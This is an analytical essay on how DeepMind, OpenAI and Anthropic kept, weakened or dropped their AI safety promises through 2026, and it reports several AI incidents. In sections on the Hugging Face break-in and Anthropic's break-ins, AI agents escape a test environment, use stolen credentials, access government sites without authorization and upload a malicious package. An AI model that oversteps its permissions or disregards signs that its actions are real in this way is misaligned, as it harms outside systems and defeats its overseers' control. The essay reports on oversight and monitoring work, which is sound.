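In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available some weeks before it published a report on the model's safety testing. Sixty British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The report's delay was a small matter for a model of that strength, but it came when caution would have slowed the launch.

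Hassabis blames the race for much of this hurry. He told Mallaby that it was wartime and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". Mallaby agrees that labs lost their incentives to move gradually once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. In September 2026, OpenAI representatives said they had talked with Anthropic and Google about jointly pausing development, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

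DeepMind's record fits the tragic reading best. Its founders asked for a legal check before the sale and were still asking for one seven years later, and Hassabis really had been in less of a hurry than his competitor. But the record lacks the sense of guilt that Walzer expected of someone with dirty hands. When Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, asked Hassabis what had and had not gone to plan since 2010, he began by saying that the broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps" (Stanford GSB, 2026).

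Self-deception remains possible for two reasons. If the rumor about the ethics board was right, the board was meant partly to put AGI in the hands of three people who trusted themselves with it. Hassabis also stayed as one safeguard after another failed, and he may have done so because he had come to think of himself as the safeguard.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and its profit cap

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid DeepMind's problem by making it a nonprofit, with no owner or shareholders to press it to put profit before safety. But research on large models needed computing power, and OpenAI was looking for bargains within months of its launch. By August 2016 it was running its research on Amazon's machines under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to Microsoft documents described by GeekWire.

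In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap was meant to keep the enormous profits of AGI from going to a few shareholders. It did little to reduce ordinary commercial pressure, because someone who invested $10 million could make a profit of $990 million before reaching it. Kahn (2019) noted that OpenAI accepted $1 billion from Microsoft less than four years after it was founded as a stand against corporate control of AI.

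The operating agreement was stricter. Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* quotes its statement that the duty to OpenAI's mission took precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit", and that the company might never make one. At least one person at Microsoft had already foreseen a conflict, writing in a message that they could not imagine the donors had funded an open effort only for it to "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers filed the message as an exhibit in *Musk v. OpenAI*. Musk's side chose which documents to file, so its exhibits are a partial record. The trial made a lot of new evidence public, but there was no ruling on the merits and so no finding about what the evidence proved.

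Another safeguard limited Microsoft, whose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, so that the most powerful systems would stay under the nonprofit's control. Willison (2026), a programmer who traced the clause through OpenAI's public statements, found that it seemed to end on April 27, 2026. Like DeepMind's ethics board, the clause depended on somebody declaring that AGI had arrived, and nobody had done so.

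### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI made its most unusual promise in the charter it published in April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

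Unlike the nonprofit and the profit cap, this clause addressed the race itself. In terms of the race models, it would have reduced the number of teams just as the race became most dangerous. It also required OpenAI to admit that a rival was careful enough to deserve its help. OpenAI was never likely to do so, because it had begun out of distrust of the leading lab.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker that bears on how seriously OpenAI meant the clause. According to Tech Brew's account of the investigation, Amodei's notes show that he argued for the promise, his top safety demand during the 2019 Microsoft negotiations, and found out as the deal closed that Microsoft had received the power to veto any such merger. Amodei later founded a competitor, so his notes give one side's view. If they are accurate, OpenAI gave Microsoft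 the power to block the promised merger about a year after making the promise, while still including it in its public charter.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate for help, and by 2026 people at both companies thought very powerful AI might be close. OpenAI's inaction can be defended on the grounds that several labs, including some in China, are close together, so helping one competitor would not end the race, and that competition law might be an obstacle. But OpenAI has also moved away from the idea. *Their principles*, by the pseudonymous caput, counts 12 mentions of AGI in the 2018 charter and two in the principles OpenAI published in 2026, which are organized around gradual release.

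### Five days in November

OpenAI's nonprofit control faced its one serious test on November 17, 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. Fortune (2023) explained that the board could do this because its directors answered to no shareholders and, under the charter, their "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Microsoft had committed billions of dollars but had no vote. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained that "surprises are bad" and asked for changes in governance.

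The board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many were about to sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The nonprofit had legal control throughout, but it could not run an AI lab without employees or computing power.

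The dispute over Altman's dismissal was about trust as well as safety. Lawyers hired by OpenAI to review the dismissal concluded in 2024 that it came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. But the directors' complaints are hard to separate from safety. Helen Toner, one of the four who voted to remove him, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which would have left it unable to judge beforehand whether the release was safe.

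Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos about Altman compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, which the New Yorker's reporters called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Tech Brew says the allegations included deceiving the board about safety protocols. These remain allegations, and both men left to start competing companies. But Sutskever had helped found OpenAI with Altman, and voting to remove him considerably weakened Sutskever's own position there.

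Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement clause, told Fortune (2024) that his worries about the company's culture began before the dismissal. He thought the removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety made matters worse. He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI's risks and said the company's lobbyists and communications staff were gaining influence.

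### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, a few months before the board acted, OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Safety researchers at an AI company compete with product teams for chips, and a fixed share would protect them when chips were scarce.

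People familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and never delivered the promised share. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike, who moved to Anthropic, wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The same story reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August. The Decoder names several of the others who left and attributes the departures to a loss of trust in Altman.

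Unforeseeable events do not easily explain why OpenAI abandoned a four-year promise in its first year. The company knew in 2023 that it was short of chips, which was why the team needed a guarantee. OpenAI said that safety work continued in other teams, but this was different from the promise that had persuaded people to join.

### The 2025 restructuring

Investors wanted ordinary shares without a profit cap, and OpenAI at first proposed to end the nonprofit's control. After objections from former employees and pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, so the nonprofit would stay in charge and receive a large block of shares. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted that a future board could therefore in theory dismiss Altman again, but that he now had much tighter control of the board.

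The restructuring, which took effect that October, abolished the cap and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. In return, the attorneys general won a narrower protection that may be more useful. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how the company develops and releases models, and supposedly can stop a release.

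The group's word "supposedly" is fair, because the public has not seen the committee overrule the company. The committee could still be effective without doing so, if managers hold models back because they expect it to object. On paper, at least, OpenAI kept a stronger safeguard than a purely commercial company would have, and it did so because outsiders insisted.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers for information they needed for a task (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate. The agents had breached another company's security while nobody outside OpenAI was using them, so a safeguard that applied only at release would have come too late.

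OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. Right after the break-in, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

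Monitoring also came to require much more computing power. Automated monitors now watched frontier models when they used tools in training and tests, and staff had to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that the extra monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for halting development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI decided that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It tightened its controls and kept much of the work on Astra paused, roughly as the framework required. It also announced that it would rewrite the framework, and by early September it had released GPT-6 Astra. The safeguards may have been adequate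 by then, but OpenAI had both written the standard and decided that it had been met.

OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman also said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". That same month, however, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The reorganization did not necessarily weaken that work, but because OpenAI had earlier disbanded its Superalignment team, outsiders had reason to wonder whether it would.

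### What the pauses cost

OpenAI stopped again on September 20, this time halting training and evaluation of its most advanced models until October 1. It had just disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. On September 28 it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI worried that it might act without permission along the way.

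These measures are better evidence than any essay because they required sacrifices. OpenAI gave up two weeks of one kind of training and then eleven days of its most important work, in an industry where a lead may last less than a month. The company says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and there is no good reason to doubt it.

But a selfish company might have done the same. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits, new laws and frightened customers. It was also short of chips. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September because Astra was using so much computing power. Pausing a training run frees chips for paying customers, though nobody has shown that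 OpenAI used them that way. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives were due at the White House, and experts told the Associated Press that the labs wanted to look like cautious market leaders before going public.

So the pauses are weak evidence about motive and better evidence about competition. For years AI executives had said that no single lab could slow down without falling behind, yet in 2026 OpenAI slowed down twice, on its own, and remained at the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts something like this when the danger is high enough. The pauses were short, and a six-month stop might have had a different result. But OpenAI's leaders can no longer say that competition rules out any unilateral restraint.

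On the day it delayed the model, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Regulators expect such arguments for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they were not yet required.

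In November, OpenAI set firmer rules, dividing its precautions into stages for research, use by its own staff and release to outsiders. Frontier training would run without an internet connection, and a central system could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. These rules address what went wrong in the summer quite directly, but they don't limit how capable the models may become.

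### Three dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It gave no details, but said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

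The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR about the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

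Both accounts could be partly true. A company that gives evaluators access needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and conscientious people can break such rules. But OpenAI had invited METR to investigate an embarrassing failure, and then dismissed a man whose job was talking to METR, apparently over how he did it. In 2024 it had also dismissed two researchers with ties to its safety work for alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Outsiders can't say who was right without knowing what the three shared in 2026 and whether METR had permission to receive it. Either way, the researchers' fear that colleagues would now be less willing to disagree openly is reasonable, because people who don't know exactly what was forbidden will tend to avoid anything close to it.

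### The assessors arrive

Five weeks later OpenAI announced four embedded assessors, a step the researchers' letter had urged. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to see whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

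The researchers interviewed in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the program fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

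OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits the company with choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. But he thinks the program plainly does not meet Altman's pledge, and finds it ominous that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. In OpenAI's favor, the terms let Apollo tell the public what limits it worked under, so OpenAI cannot easily pass off a narrow review as a thorough one.

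OpenAI's record as a whole fits self-deception better than the other readings. Its founders foresaw that money would tempt them and designed sensible protections, but they relied on OpenAI to enforce these against itself, and the protections usually failed when they threatened growth. The failure in 2023 also has the structure Niebuhr required. Brockman had called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool, and the mission did attract the staff and investors who built a company the nonprofit could no longer govern. When the nonprofit board tried to act on that mission, those same people made it impossible.

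The cynical reading remains possible for Altman. The memos accuse him of deceiving other people rather than himself, and if Microsoft's veto was as Amodei's notes describe it, somebody at OpenAI knew that the charter's boldest promise was weaker than it seemed. A purely cynical account of the company is harder to believe after 2026, when it paused to its own disadvantage and let in assessors who can publish what they find. If OpenAI widens the assessors' access when the pilots end, including access to employees it has not approved, it will be asking others to take less on trust.

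## What Anthropic promised, changed and gave up

If Amodei's notes are accurate, he watched OpenAI bargain away its boldest safety promise as it closed its deal with Microsoft. Anthropic, the company he founded next, made promises that were in some ways harder to undo, as one would expect, but the most demanding one lasted less than two and a half years.

### Second-best models

Nobody seems to have written down Anthropic's earliest assurance. Several people who spoke with its leaders in the first years came away believing that the company would build models near the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, leaving competitors to advance the state of the art in publicly available models. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, both understood this as a commitment. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who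 talked with Amodei at some length in October 2022, remembered it as company policy.

For a while Anthropic behaved as they expected. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it had delayed the first Claude by about six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race". The first two versions, released in 2023, were weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. But in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by its own account advanced the frontier.

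Some employees later said that staying behind had never been an explicit commitment, only what the company was generally trying to do at the time. That could be true. Amodei may have sincerely described a current strategy to listeners who wanted to hear a promise, though it is less likely that all three made the same mistake by chance. Either way, Anthropic abandoned this approach without clearly telling anyone that its policy had changed. An investor or engineer who had joined because of the policy would have had to infer the change from a product launch.

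By 2026 the company had almost reversed its position. In an October reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei said he had learned repeatedly that a company has more influence at the frontier. After the White House accord, Anthropic said more bluntly that "you can't do safety from second place". Experience may really have taught Amodei this, but it is also what his investors would have wanted him to conclude.

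Anthropic did put another early assurance in writing, in its 2023 statement of strategy, *Core Views on AI Safety*. The statement considered the possibility that nobody can make advanced AI safe. Because the signs might be hard to spot, the company said it should always act as if this might be true until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. If things looked that bad, its job would be to "sound the alarm". Anthropic never published what evidence would settle the matter. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that developers would have no way to control the technology. This reversed the burden of proof, because the 2023 statement had required evidence of safety. His calls for pacing in 2026 are closer to what Anthropic promised in that statement.

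### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied specific safety requirements to how dangerous its models were. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. A model would reach the third level if, for example, it substantially raised the risk of someone using it to cause a catastrophe. Each level had requirements for preventing theft and misuse of the model. If its models were becoming dangerous faster than it could meet these requirements, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful ones until it caught up.

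The company kept to the policy in at least one important case. In May 2025 it applied the third level's protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them.

But Anthropic had also begun to loosen the policy. From October 2024, it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protections, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. It dropped a commitment to define each safety level before training models at the level below. Shortly before releasing Opus 4, it also narrowed the protections against insider theft that the third level required. Anthropic presented such revisions as improvements based on experience, and some probably were, because the 2023 policy relied on guesses about models that did not yet exist. Critics complained that the company did not draw attention to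 what it was removing.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral promise to pause. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the replacement, which says the company will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic decides whether it has such a lead, and if it doesn't, this commitment does not require a delay. The 2023 promise would have applied however close the race was, except in an extreme emergency. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead is under a month, the new commitment may never apply.

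Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone makes little sense while competitors keep going, although in Gan's model one lab's restraint still lowers the risk. Amodei later added that the company needed flexibility.

A bigger problem is that none of this was new in 2026. Anthropic's founders had worked for a rival and knew in 2023 that rivals would not wait. A promise to pause regardless of competition is only useful because competition makes pausing unattractive, so strong competition is a poor reason to withdraw it. The founders may have honestly expected less pressure, but in that case they overestimated their ability to withstand it.

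Anthropic also wrote a "frontier compliance framework" to supplement the RSP. SB 53 makes such frameworks legally binding. Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker framework of this kind, and that it contains nothing binding about how the company uses models internally. A cautious corporate lawyer would recommend such a framework, because it is risky to put more than necessary into a document that a state can enforce. But internal use is where an AI would help build its successor, and where the Hugging Face break-in began.

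Amodei wrote in his November essay that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". This goes further than the February policy because it has no exception for a close race. But it is only a parenthetical remark, with no test for when to stop and nobody outside the company to apply one.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Founders who doubt that they can keep their promises can give someone else the power to enforce them. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to do this. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance,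 2023).

Amodei's own thinking about investors showed why some such check was needed. When Anthropic considered taking money from the Gulf states, he wrote that the implicit promise of further investment could give investors "soft power" and make their demands harder to resist. He thought Anthropic should hold firm if they asked for anything.

Critics doubted that the Trust could do much. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and complained that the company had not published the details. Many of those details became public on October 26, 2026, in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The filing describes five kinds of stock.

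| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One vote per share on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
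| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |

Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only the Class A shares are for sale. Public investors can therefore never outvote the founders on general matters and have no say over most of the board. This answers the fear that ordinary stockholders would push the Trust aside to make more money.

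It does not address the same fear about the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave. Unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, the founders and employees would not need to threaten to quit. They also own stock, so unlike the trustees, they are not disinterested.

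Mowshowitz adds that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. It chose Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as a director, and critics found no sign that he had taken much interest in catastrophic risk. The Trust is not publicly known to have overruled management.

Anthropic still gave up something compared with an ordinary technology company. Founders often keep control through special shares, as Mark Zuckerberg did at Meta, but they rarely let disinterested outsiders choose most of the board. A board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive, so Amodei risks losing his job if he loses the confidence of the trustees and his colleagues. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026) notes that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, while concentrating authority in a small group.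 The founders protected the mission well against investors' greed but much less well against their own mistakes, which are what Niebuhr would have worried about.

### Two lists

The leak of Anthropic's draft federal bill in October 2026 led to an unusually direct argument about all this. After reading the company's response, Calvin asked what sort of company Anthropic was, and listed nine things that made him wonder:

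1. It has a team designing its own chips.
2. It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power.
3. Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.
4. It spends massive amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research.
5. It dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop.
6. It wrote the weaker compliance framework.
7. It played down Claude's break-ins in a letter to Congress.
8. It made the comment about second place.
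9. It shared the draft bill limiting state law with Congress.

Amodei answered on October 21. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that people had viewed his reply more than 800,000 times by that afternoon. It offered nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer:

1. It helped to pass SB 53 and other state laws.
2. It put very strict biological safeguards on its models.
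3. It held back Mythos, then its most powerful kind of model.
4. It published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with proposals for regulating companies like itself.
5. It refused terms that the US Department of War demanded.
6. It supported controls on exporting chips.
7. It declined to sell to companies under Chinese control.
8. It published long reports on its models and their risks.
9. It gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

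Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three items on Calvin's list better and took responsibility for them. He defended the two policy changes and called the first four items ordinary business. He said his own list far outweighed Calvin's.

A company could do everything on both lists, because they mostly cover different things. Calvin's is largely about how fast Anthropic builds AI and what could make it slow down. Amodei's is about who may use the models, what the public learns about them, and which laws the company supports.

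According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Calvin also wrote that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's employees would have condemned it. In a similar earlier case, OpenAI was heavily criticized in 2024 for agreements that kept former employees from disparaging it, and it then emerged that Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. Anthropic stopped using them after the criticism of OpenAI.

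### What the sacrifices cost

Amodei says Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, a small group of partners used them for cyberdefense. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, and argued that the wait gave companies time to prepare.

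A company that cared only about profit would also have had some reason to wait, because selling a model that is very good at breaking into computers invites lawsuits and angry governments. But four months is a long time when a competitor may release something better any week, so it would probably have settled for weaker safeguards and an earlier launch.

Anthropic lost sales because of the delay, but the delay did little to slow its research because its staff already had the model. In an internal survey from March 2026, during the delay, the median estimate among 130 employees was that Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, and people tend to overestimate such gains. Even so, the company was using Mythos to develop later models while its customers waited.

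The biological safeguards are better evidence of motive than the Mythos delay, because they continue to hurt Anthropic's business. They add to computing costs and block some legitimate science. Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict they are and that rivals use this to win customers. He also says that Anthropic's trials of whether its models help people with biological weapons have had worrying results, and that the company has blocked possible attempts. Fear of being blamed for an epidemic would lead any large company to take some precautions, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic goes further than competitors who face the same blame.

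Anthropic gave up less money by supporting SB 53 but lost more goodwill. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill openly, and that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of regulatory capture. Anthropic already published much of what the bill required, so complying was cheap, and the law would hold its rivals to the same requirements. A company might have supported the bill for those commercial reasons alone, though none of Anthropic's major rivals openly did. In 2024 Anthropic had been less supportive of SB 1047, a stricter California bill. It pressed the legislature to remove provisions that allowed enforcement before any harm had occurred, then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

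The federal draft is harder to defend. Since 2024 Anthropic had said that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under the draft leaked in October, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, with an independent evaluator's assessment to support its case. Mowshowitz objects that officials would depend on an evaluator the lab had picked, and that with risks this large, the government should be able to block a model before arguing its case.

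Anthropic's Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. Mowshowitz notes that the government had already blocked the company's model Fable 5 without any formal procedure, and *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) includes a White House shutdown in its timeline of the company's first half of 2026. Anthropic therefore had good reason to want due process, though it also had an obvious commercial interest in a high bar for halting models. Cimino agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and promised to revise the section on state law.

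The dispute with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, is the clearest case of Anthropic losing business on principle. Anthropic had won a two-year, $200 million agreement with the department in 2025, and that autumn Amodei boasted of Claude's use on classified networks. In early 2026 the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Amodei said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that the Pentagon kept insisting on "all lawful use" and never meaningfully accepted these exceptions. The Pentagon then stopped using Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can also drive away military contractors. President Trump accused the company of selfishness that endangered American troops.

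OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours. It says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say its agreement allows broad military use. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts, but Anthropic could not have counted on that gain when it refused the contract, and most commercial firms in its place would have accepted.

Within a few weeks, Anthropic defied the government over how others could use its models and weakened the RSP, releasing itself from a promise about how it would build them. Ben Thompson, who writes about technology business, argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively and even to challenge the government. His explanation fits the change to the RSP better than the Pentagon dispute, in which the company lost a customer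 by acting on its conviction.

The rest of Amodei's list is mixed. Refusing Chinese-controlled customers reduces Anthropic's revenue, but export controls help it commercially by holding back Chinese competitors. The gift of stock may be the largest item in dollar terms, since 5% of a trillion-dollar company is worth $50 billion, but giving away wealth does not make a model safer. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot in making the nine decisions and doesn't suspect a scheme behind them, though he thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

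### Twice as fast

On November 5, two weeks after Amodei's reply, METR published an analysis of Anthropic's internal data that independently supported Calvin's complaint about speed. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The researchers, who had also interviewed staff, believed that much of the speedup came from AI itself.

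The study covered about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, and Amodei published his first call for pacing on September 12. It would be unfair to expect a company's rate of progress to fall within six weeks of an essay, especially one that asked the whole industry to slow down together. METR's comparison with 2025 also covers a year in which Amodei mostly wasn't calling for a slowdown. But nothing in the finding suggests that Anthropic had begun to restrain itself by October.

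In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic told investors that it would bring in embedded evaluators on its own but would do the rest of the pacing only with the whole industry. He describes its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", and says the company warns investors that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. By his count, it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Companies must warn investors in a prospectus about anything that could ruin them, so Anthropic would naturally emphasize the danger of falling behind. Still, Amodei was telling the public that the industry should limit recursive self-improvement while his company was telling investors that its business depended on it.

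Anthropic deserves credit for letting outsiders learn about the acceleration. It invited METR in, gave it internal data, and faced an unflattering report the same month as its stock-market debut. A firm interested only in its share price would have waited until after the sale. METR does not take payment for such work, and under the terms Anthropic announced in October, the company can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the embedded evaluators' reports.

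### The break-ins and the risk report

Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions one of these incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software.

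Anthropic's explanations are hard to reconcile. In the letter that Calvin criticized, it told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". In its assessment that September, it judged the behavior misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide this. The letter's wording is defensible, because recklessness is not quite the same as having the wrong goals. But a member of Congress who read only the letter would have blamed the test setup and worried less about Claude. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

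The company's published risk reports had a similar weakness. In them, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and outside reviewers have twice found the argument less sound than the conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of it. In the autumn, METR found such a speedup at Anthropic.

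METR's October review examined the claim in Anthropic's report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also suggested to METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

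Together with the finding on speed, this is worrying. If the models are safe chiefly because they cannot yet do enough damage, Anthropic's margin of safety shrinks as it improves them, and it is now improving them about twice as fast. That counts against the strategy reading, which depends on a careful lab's safeguards. But METR did not compare Anthropic with its competitors, so Anthropic could still be safer than they are.

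### Waiting until January

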